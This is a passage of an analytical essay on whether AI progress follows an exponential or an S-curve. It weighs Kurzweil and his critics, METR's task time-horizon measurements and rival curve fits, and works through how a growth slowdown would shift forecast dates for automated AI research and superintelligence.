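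Successors can also be late for reasons unrelated to their quality. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click* reports research finding that a new technology's superiority explained only a very small part of whether it reached mainstream use, and that the surrounding technologies mattered more. Electric cars, for instance, need charging stations and garages that can repair them, as well as good batteries.

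### Kurzweil's critics

#### Modis: the chain bends too

The physicist Theodore Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another but argues that the whole chain levels off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he describes small S-curves that together form a larger one, which he calls the envelope. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves.

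Kurzweil accepts that there is a final limit, set by how much computation matter and energy can support, but expects it to matter only in a couple of centuries. They therefore disagree about how high the ceiling is. Modis's evidence for a low ceiling comes mainly from fitting curves, and several of his forecasts have since failed:

- He expected at most three more generations of Moore's law, an increase of less than eightfold in the number of transistors on a processor. Eight times the 3.1 billion on Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 is about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021.
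- He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, followed by a lull before any new wave. By 2023 about two-thirds of the world was online. Even if everyone in the US and the EU was, the share elsewhere must have been above 60%.
- He inferred from the shortening gaps between versions of Windows that the technology was 69% to 80% exhausted. But Microsoft then waited more than six years to follow Windows 10, longer than it had taken to replace Windows XP, the version he placed at the middle of the curve.

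Modis's two fits to world population show how little such curves reveal about the envelope. Data from the twentieth century gave a ceiling of roughly 9 billion people. Data since the time of Christ gave 1.75 trillion, by about the year 2700, with an error of up to 75% either way. In an earlier critique, *The Singularity Myth*, Modis had accused Kurzweil of neglecting scientific practices such as estimating uncertainties. He reports his own here, but the gap between the two ceilings is far larger than the error he gives.

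The Windows example relies on a general rule in Modis's model that the small curves last longest near the middle of the envelope and get shorter towards both ends. He infers that a technology is about 87% used up if its products start to change three times as often as they used to. Kurzweil thinks that the time between major new methods halves every decade, but he takes this as a sign of acceleration. Shorter intervals between new AI methods therefore can't show by themselves whether progress is close to its end, as Modis's theory implies, or speeding up, as Kurzweil's does.

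#### Allen and Greaves: the complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied that Kurzweil's law describes past behaviour and isn't a law of physics, so it could stop holding. They also argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because software with human-level intelligence would require a deep scientific understanding of how the brain produces thought. In their view, such understanding gets harder to extend as it grows, because each discovery reveals more detail to explain, an effect they called the "complexity brake".

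Kurzweil answered a week later. He compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics, which are reliable even though nobody can predict what a single gas molecule will do. On software, he cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took one minute in 2003. Faster processors sped it up about 1,000-fold and better algorithms another 43,000-fold, for a total of 43 million. He also argued that a description of the brain can't be endlessly complex, because the genome that specifies the brain compresses to about 50 million bytes.

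The thermodynamics comparison is weak because a gas contains trillions of trillions of molecules, whose irregularities average out, while Kurzweil's law for computing depends on four handovers. But Allen and Greaves were wrong about what software would require. Developers built today's language models with very little understanding of the brain, and learned much of what works by trying it at scale. Kurzweil did not foresee this either, since he thought the most promising route was to copy the brain's design. The complexity brake may still apply to sciences such as biology, and it resembles Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas get harder to find.

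#### Studying only the survivors

A more basic weakness of Kurzweil's chart is that it shows computing because computing's exponential growth lasted. If each handover to a new technology had an even chance of succeeding, about 63 of 1,000 fields would have an unbroken record after four handovers. A historian who studied only those 63 would find that every handover had succeeded and might expect the next one to succeed too, although its chance would still be one half.

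Growth in computing since 2001 is better evidence, because Kurzweil named the field in advance. It supports his claim that growth would continue through new kinds of chip, but not that it would accelerate. The aircraft speed record shows that growth can stall even after a successful change of method. In 1965, a chart of the record would have shown nearly six decades of growth, including the change from propellers to jets, but the record has risen very little since.

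### The sequence of AI methods

Since about 2020, AI developers have relied on several methods in turn. They first scaled up pretraining, then added reinforcement learning for reasoning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Next they had models reason for longer on each problem, and later they had many copies of a model work together as a team of agents.

The evidence is strongest for reasoning. When OpenAI introduced o1, it reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. The two models have the same pretraining loss, so better text prediction can't explain the difference. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have also risen nearly twice as fast since 2024 as they did before.

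Using more computation to answer each question also helps, but it is expensive. OpenAI raised o1's score from 74% to 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% by choosing among 1,000 answers with a trained scoring system. Generating 1,000 answers instead of one therefore cut the errors by nearly three-quarters. That improvement justifies the expense for an important unsolved problem, but not for most everyday work.

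There is less evidence that teams of agents affect the general pace. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent directing several helpers beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own research test. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a separate web-browsing test, token count alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from using more computation, which dividing the work among agents makes easier. That fits Naam's view that parallel agents mostly make work faster.

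Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 might be a sign that something newer is speeding up progress. It scored 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention AI's contribution to AI research as a possible cause of acceleration, but caution that Fable's score is a single data point. Better pretraining could also explain the score.

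Pretraining does not fit the story of one method replacing another. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply in 2026, while the company was also using reinforcement learning. As with Christensen's disk components, the method that outsiders had declared exhausted still had a lot of room to improve. This helps the trend because the gains multiply when developers improve both methods at once. But it weakens the claim that AI kept improving because new methods took over from one that had reached its limit.

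### Whether the next method will arrive in time

Jin, Ni and colleagues tried to forecast AI as a series of S-curves in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025). They fitted a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950 and checked the result against counts of AI papers. They estimate that the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and will fade around 2035–2040 unless a fundamentally new technology appears.

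This forecast deserves little weight for three reasons. Counts of famous systems and papers measure activity, and a field can produce fewer famous systems while each one gets much more capable. The data end in 2023, so the estimated peak falls just after the last observation, which is where Sandberg and colleagues found that curves fitted too early tend to put it. The forecast also holds only if no fundamentally new technology appears, and the two sides disagree about whether one will.

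Jin and colleagues describe a more useful history, in which AI has had three peaks and two troughs since the 1950s. Interest in expert systems, which followed rules written by hand, collapsed in the late 1980s, and deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition came about 25 years later, in 2012. A record that starts with the scaling of language models leaves out such long waits for a successor, just as a chart of surviving technologies leaves out the failures. This history is an imperfect guide, because the field now has far more money, researchers and computing power, as well as AI systems that help with the research. These should shorten the wait, though nobody can say by how much.

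A more specific worry is that pretraining, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and teams of agents all compete for the same chips, so a slowdown in chips would affect every one of them. Wiring and processor design, by contrast, improved separately, so their growth rates added. Reinforcement learning could grow faster than the total compute budget for a while because it started with a small share of it. A new method could repeat that only if it also started small and used compute much more efficiently. A method that learned far more from each example would help more, because it would reduce the need for both chips and text.

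For forecasts only a few years ahead, it may be more useful to look for prototypes than to count past successes. Successors have usually existed long before they took over. Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930, 15 years before a jet set the speed record, and Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947, about a decade before transistors displaced tubes in new computers. The delay in AI has been much shorter. Researchers showed in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to reason step by step, and o1 followed less than three years later.

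Even at that speed, a method that could keep the trend going in 2028 has probably already been tested in early experiments, though outsiders may not know about it. The first public rumours of OpenAI's work on reasoning appeared in November 2023, ten months before the company released o1.

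## S-curves fitted to measures of AI capability

Forecasters can fit a curve to AI capability itself, instead of examining each input separately, and see whether the curve bends. Most test scores are poorly suited to this because they can't exceed 100%, so scores on any test that models get good at will follow an S-curve. METR's time horizon has no such maximum because it measures ability by how long tasks take humans. METR fits an exponential to it, while a rival fit to the same data puts the bend in mid-2025.

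### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If a task has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates its length. Each model tries each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

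For each model, METR fits this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This curve is also logistic, but it relates success to task length, and it would have the same shape whether or not progress over the years was exponential.

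When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR had measured its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. These imply a logistic slope β of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task. Such probabilities are averages, and results vary widely among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

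METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Its original 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and the line explained 98% of the variation. For recent models, the doubling time is closer to four months. Linear growth and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted the original data much worse than the exponential trend. METR rejects a logistic trend because it sees no sign of slowing and because fits to the early part of an S-curve give unstable estimates of the ceiling.

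### An S-curve that bends in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) think METR dismissed the S-curve too quickly. They fitted a single logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. METR had fitted the same kind of curve and reported an inflection point far in the future.

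A logistic curve's inflection point is halfway to its ceiling, so this fit also implies a maximum. METR estimated a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. These estimates suggest a time horizon of around 100 minutes at the inflection point in early June, and so a ceiling of a little over three hours.

Ge and colleagues then built a second model, which separates two sources of ability:

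h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The forecast multiplies two terms, base ability and reasoning, each of which follows its own logistic curve over time. Base ability comes from pretraining and from later training that doesn't involve reasoning. The reasoning term is zero for models not trained to reason. The terms multiply because reasoning improves a model only if its base ability is already strong. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability levelled off when further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning kept total ability rising for a while. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens.

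The first half of that story fitted OpenAI's nearly flat pretraining loss when they wrote it, but not the steep fall that followed.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of the model, which multiplies several equally steep logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection point, then more slowly after each one, and by the last it is within a factor of four of its ceiling. So growth ends if no new technology arrives. Few people would dispute that, and Ge and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough will come.

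On a logarithmic plot, the theorem's curve starts bending downwards at the first inflection point, but METR's data bend upwards at about the time of o1. The fitted model can reproduce the upward bend because its reasoning term switches on only with the first reasoning models, a feature the theorem doesn't include.

#### Why the fit depends on raw minutes

Ge and colleagues compare their curves by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the predicted and measured horizons. The typical miss in this table is its square root, taking the horizons to be in minutes:

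| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Error in raw time | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Likelihood of the task results | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Error in the logarithm of time | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | Likelihood of the task results | 512 | 23 |
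| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Likelihood of the task results | 2,875 | 54 |

The single logistic curve has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve that was fitted to minimise that error. Squared error in raw time also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10% error for GPT-5 is about 14 minutes, or 188 when squared, while predicting twice the true value for an old model with a one-minute horizon gives a squared error of only 1. Squared error in log time would instead give the twofold error about 53 times as much weight as the 10% error.

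A fit in raw time can therefore get the years from 2019 to 2023 badly wrong while adding almost nothing to its total error. It mostly describes the last handful of models, whose horizons rose from about an hour and a half by tens of minutes at a time. Those few points look like a straight line on an ordinary plot, so the fit places them in the middle of the logistic curve, which is nearly straight.

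Fitting the logarithms of these data is better than fitting the raw values, because the measurement errors are proportional to the values. According to METR, its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which is more than an hour for GPT-5 and a second or two for GPT-2. Minimising raw error penalises a ten-minute miss equally for both models.

The bottom row of the table is further evidence that the errors depend on the fitting procedure. Two multiplied exponentials can reproduce METR's single exponential if the reasoning term has no effect, so their best fit can't have a larger error than METR's. The fit in the table has more than eight times METR's error because the procedure was optimising something other than this error.

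Ge and colleagues admit most of this. They say that the comparison is unfair because the curves were fitted to different objectives, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested each curve on the data used to fit it. They add that the assumption that abilities multiply needs much more checking and that two components are too few. They regard both the plateau and continued exponential growth as plausible.

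### How the forecasts turned out

The single S-curve has a ceiling of a little over three hours, and METR had published a higher estimate before the preprint appeared. On 19 December 2025, it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That alone was weak evidence against the ceiling, because the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

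Ge and colleagues' model with separate base and reasoning curves did less badly. If METR's seven-month trend continued from GPT-5, the time horizon would reach about seven hours in early July 2026, and the model's forecast for that date was still close to METR's. By then the reasoning curve would be at its halfway point and the base curve well past its halfway point, so the model's ceiling should be no more than about 14 hours. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was already near that ceiling in February, though the estimate's uncertainty interval includes seven hours.

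The original, slower exponential was also too low in early 2026, though by less than the S-curve. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, slightly above what that long-run trend implied. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative and raised the 24-hour forecast to over 100 hours.

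### When the tasks run out

METR's tasks could no longer measure the models that had proved the forecast wrong with much precision. The set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. No task was longer than 30 hours, so METR had very few failures from which to estimate the model's limit. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 went up to 66 hours.

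With so few hard tasks, the estimate also depends heavily on choices that used to matter little. METR tried several on Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 12-hour estimate |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use another reasonable curve for success against task length | Up to 35% lower |
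| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |

The first row is perverse because doing better shortens the model's horizon. A few careless failures on very easy tasks make the fitted slope shallower, which lengthens the horizon at the far end. The second row comes mostly from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

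None of these changes alone would bring Opus 4.6 down to three hours, so a bend in June 2025 still doesn't fit the data. But because of them, the difference between a 12-hour model and an 8-hour one means little.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons because an error in the task lengths tends to shift every model's horizon together. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The public data can't rule out one bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the longest tasks look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

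Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. The paper found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons thus took less improvement in capability than it seemed to, but this can't explain the growth since o3, whose horizon was already above 90 minutes.

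#### A saturated test and a saturated ability

When an ordinary benchmark has too few hard questions, scores appear to plateau because every good model gets 97% or 98%. METR's chart shows very wide error bars instead, because a model that passes nearly every task could have almost any time horizon above the longest tasks. The chart is therefore unlikely to show a false plateau, but it also couldn't show a real one if ability levelled off beyond the range of the tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

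Researchers can tell the two kinds of saturation apart by adding harder tasks and seeing whether models keep improving on them. METR did this in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the new set has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. So models saturated the old tasks while their ability was still growing, at least where software can check the answer.

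Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These low scores don't show that progress has leveled off. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two verbal ratings can't establish a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to determine.

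The measure may also stop making sense before anything saturates. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but a team can split a month-long project and nearly always splits a year-long one. Very few year-long tasks are indivisible in the way a one-hour bug fix is. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and hand work to one another, they might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

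### Four curves through the same points

The failure of one S-curve doesn't show that the exponential is right. A forum post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyses METR's results using a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability score and each task its own difficulty, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It then fits four shapes to the growth of ability. Because difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

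All four shapes fit about equally well, and their forecasts for the 50% horizon are years apart:

| Growth of ability | Horizon of one month (95% interval) | Horizon of 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
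| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact. Even so, the choice of shape moves the 125-year date by up to two and a half years among the three curves that reach it, and the fourth never does. The data points alone give no reason to prefer one row to another.

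METR's data points do count against one kind of slowdown, in which horizons grow at a gradually falling percentage rate. The power law can bend either way, and when fitted to the data it bends upwards. An S-curve also bends upwards at first, so the data don't rule out the saturating curve. An objector can still say that a ceiling is coming, but not that METR's data already show horizons approaching it.

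A member of METR's staff replied that the exponential and a slightly faster power law would probably fit best if the analysis went back to 2019. The post's author added the older models, and the four shapes still fit almost equally well. This supports Ge and colleagues' more modest claim that these forecasts are fragile, even though their own curve failed.

More elaborate curves don't solve the problem. Each logistic curve in a sum adds three adjustable parameters, so Jin and colleagues' multi-wave fit to the history of AI could match almost any series of booms and lulls.

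### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam objects to the measure itself. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real research is so much messier than METR's tasks that extrapolating from them says little about what AI can do at work. He compares the extrapolations with figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, and from Google, on how AI performs in their own staff's work. He also includes *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI far outgrows human ability within a few years. All his ratios are for the 80% horizon:

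| Extrapolation | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, applied to the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |
| METR's trend, applied to the leading models of 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

For the rows based on METR's trend, Naam uses horizons that forecasters inferred from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last row starts from an inferred horizon of 26.7 hours and implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, so the gap is widening.

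OpenAI's published success rates make a rough check possible. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives them for two lengths of task that researchers delegated to agents. Putting both into METR's formula, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, gives the implied horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
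| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and, as he says, has hardly grown since March. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's recent trend. Naam's claim about slow growth therefore depends on using the 80% horizon. He is right that the level is low, since the 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is less than a fifth of what METR gave Opus 4.6 in February.

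The 80% horizon is unreliable. This check extrapolates it from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of a few minutes. It also depends heavily on method. In the discussion of the trajectory reanalysis, one recent model's 80% horizon came out at 5, 42 or about 110 minutes, depending on how the analyst handled differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

Impossible tasks could also hold down measured time horizons, one of the criticisms Naam addresses in an addendum. In METR's extreme example, if 2% of the tasks in its own tests were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Similarly, if a fifth of the jobs that researchers give agents are too vague or impossible, the 80% horizon will stay near zero however good the agents get.

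OpenAI's rates are also hard to compare over time because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would make progress look faster than it was. They may also have started delegating harder jobs of the same length, which would make it look slower.

Only part of the 111-fold gap with *AI 2027* can come from the difference between benchmarks and real work. A commenter on tdo's post read the scenario's chart as showing an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. METR's figure for Opus 4.5, released that November, was about 42 minutes, so the scenario was nearly six times too high even on METR's clean tasks.

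METR had warned that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software runs a check, and it compares its eight-hour tasks to what a new hire with no background could do in a day. It also finds horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer, but with similar exponential growth. A constant gap like this delays the trend without slowing its growth rate. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 22 months. Only a widening gap would support the saturation objection, and OpenAI's figures show one clearly at 80% and barely at 50%.

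The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the 12-minute figure, although the two sound very different. A system that finishes a third of its day-long jobs will finish some very long ones, but it will still fail too often for anyone to stop checking its work.

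Naam's comparison has almost no data from Anthropic, whose models lead the public rankings. He blames the company for publishing too little, and its redactions to METR's assessment support that complaint. The data Anthropic has released suggest fast growth. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. But Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that figure, which also doesn't measure how often the work succeeded. Success rates by task length, like OpenAI's, would show whether reliability has stopped improving at Anthropic too.

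## What a slowdown does to forecast dates for superintelligence

If AI's growth slowed, the delay to superintelligence would depend on how much further AI still had to go. A slowdown that began after AI had reached the necessary level wouldn't cause any delay, so even clear evidence of a slowdown wouldn't be enough to work out how far to move a forecast date.

### Where the ceiling lies

Suppose, for illustration, that AI needs four more orders of magnitude of effective compute to automate AI research and eight to reach superintelligence. If growth levels off after three, AI reaches neither, and superintelligence is delayed until there is a successor method. If growth levels off after ten, AI reaches both, and the S-curve affects only the dates.

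With a ceiling at six, the trend ends short of superintelligence, but only after AI can take over the research that raises algorithmic efficiency. AI then reaches superintelligence only if the feedback loop can sustain itself (r × p above 1) for long enough. Even then, the remaining progress would take some time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each cycle of the loop rapidly approaches zero, and training a leading model currently takes months.

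Some writers show that a ceiling exists and then treat it as a low one. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) used a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that an agent could not make itself superintelligent by modifying itself. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper replied that Benthall had shown only an upper bound on what better algorithms can add, which doesn't matter if the bound is far above human level. Another commenter agreed that the paper overreached, but defended its point that improvement gets harder as a system becomes more capable. This increasing difficulty affects the speed of progress but is weak evidence about where progress ends.

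### A worked example

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute therefore grows 12-fold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude.

Suppose that superintelligence needs six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, a number invented for illustration. At 12-fold growth a year, AI gets there in 5.6 years, around the middle of 2032. At 2.8-fold, it takes 13.4 years. Growth might fall to that rate if compute grew only 1.4-fold a year and efficiency only doubled each year.

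Now suppose growth drops from the faster rate to the slower one after three years. The fast years cover 3.2 orders of magnitude, and the remaining 2.8 take another 6.2 years. The total is 9.2 years, which means early 2036. For any threshold of N orders of magnitude that lies beyond the bend, the calculation is:

years = 3 + (N − 3.24) / 0.447

| Orders of magnitude needed | Years at 12-fold throughout | Years if growth slows after three | Delay in years |
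|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 18.1 | 8.9 |

The same bend causes no delay in the top row and almost nine years in the bottom one. Each additional order of magnitude beyond the bend adds 2.2 years to the delay, and a bend one year earlier adds 1.4. An error of one order of magnitude in the threshold therefore shifts the forecast by about as much as an error of a year and a half in the date of the bend. Analysts have studied chips, power and money extensively, which helps to date the bend, but nobody has measured the threshold.

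### Forecasts with a slowdown built in

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, avoid part of this problem by forecasting METR's time horizon instead of superintelligence. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves only as fast as laboratories can run experiments. Once growth has settled down, this gives:

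growth of horizon = e × (1 + s) × growth of compute

All growth here is measured in logarithms. The elasticity e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and s is the growth in efficiency that comes with each unit of growth in experimental compute. Both the horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that e × (1 + s) is constant. If it stays constant, halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

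They checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share methods but differ in training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after correcting for how each model balanced its size against the amount of training text. The largest models fell slightly below the line, which might be the start of diminishing returns.

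Next they took OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, in which compute keeps close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. They compared the resulting dates with a plain extrapolation:

| Milestone | Returns to effective compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Constant | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | Constant | 4 years (2033, not 2029) |
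| One-month tasks, 80% success | Constant | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Diminishing | 7 years |

More distant milestones are delayed longer, as in the worked example, because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown begins. Allowing for even mild diminishing returns more than triples the delay to one-week tasks, and the evidence for those returns is a slight droop among a few open models.

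The model leaves out research done by AI systems, which rules out a self-sustaining loop and makes the delays too long if AI labour is already speeding up progress. It also assumes that OpenAI can raise the money it projected, which makes the delays too short if it can't. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

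The starting point is also out of date, because Whitfill and colleagues extrapolated METR's original seven-month doubling time and newer models have improved faster than that. Models ahead of the old trend will make more progress before 2028 and so have less left to make afterwards.

#### Turning task lengths into a threshold

Their elasticity of 0.45 also allows a rough guess at the threshold, if we pick a task length to mark it. Tenfold more effective compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. Starting from 16 hours, the longest horizon METR considers reliable on its older tasks, reaching a working month would take 2.2 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, a working year 4.6, and 125 years 9.2. Horizons have recently doubled every four months, nearly twice as fast as the elasticity implies if effective compute grows 12-fold a year. At the recent pace, the three figures would fall to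 1.2, 2.5 and 5.0. The threshold could therefore lie almost anywhere in the worked example's table, or be smaller than the value in its first row.

There is no agreement about which task length to use. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. That expectation has held up fairly well, given METR's later guess that AI causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours thinks a model that can do month-long tasks may be close to a human machine-learning engineer. But no task length corresponds to superintelligence. METR points out that even an infinite horizon means only that an AI can finish tasks of any length that people can do, and people's abilities are limited.

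#### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI companies will reach an intermediate milestone, the Automated Coder. This happens when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By October, 80,000 Hours was summarising the group's forecasts as an Automated Coder around 2027–2030, followed one to three years later by AI that beats human experts at almost all cognitive tasks.

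The AI Futures Project's model includes a gradual slowdown in the growth of compute. This has little effect on a median forecast of 2028, because most of the necessary growth happens before the slowdown. It mainly affects the later dates in the forecast. In a reply to a reader, the project explained that compute and human labour grow more slowly the further ahead it projects, so the same uncertainty about the inputs AI needs spreads over more years. Evidence against short timelines could therefore make its forecasters less certain about the date, as well as pushing their forecast later.

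In this model, whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the one before matters more than a slowdown. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the parameter for this assumption, one of 33, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year gap is three times the longest delay that Whitfill and colleagues report. METR's own model is easier to understand because it has only eight parameters, but the measurements are still missing.

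A one-time cut in compute delays the forecast date by a fixed amount, while slower growth delays it more with each further order of magnitude of compute required. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies limit research on AI capabilities to 15% of their compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company spends 64% of its compute on such research, so the limit would cut its research compute about fourfold, which is how much it would grow in a year at the old trend.

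### Why a miss could mean a long wait

80,000 Hours argues that the yearly chance of reaching superintelligence should be high now and fall later, making it more likely to arrive in the next five years than in the five after that. This is because AI is most likely to reach a new level while compute and research labour are growing fastest, and neither can keep up its present pace for long after 2028. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to come either soon or after a long time for the same reason.

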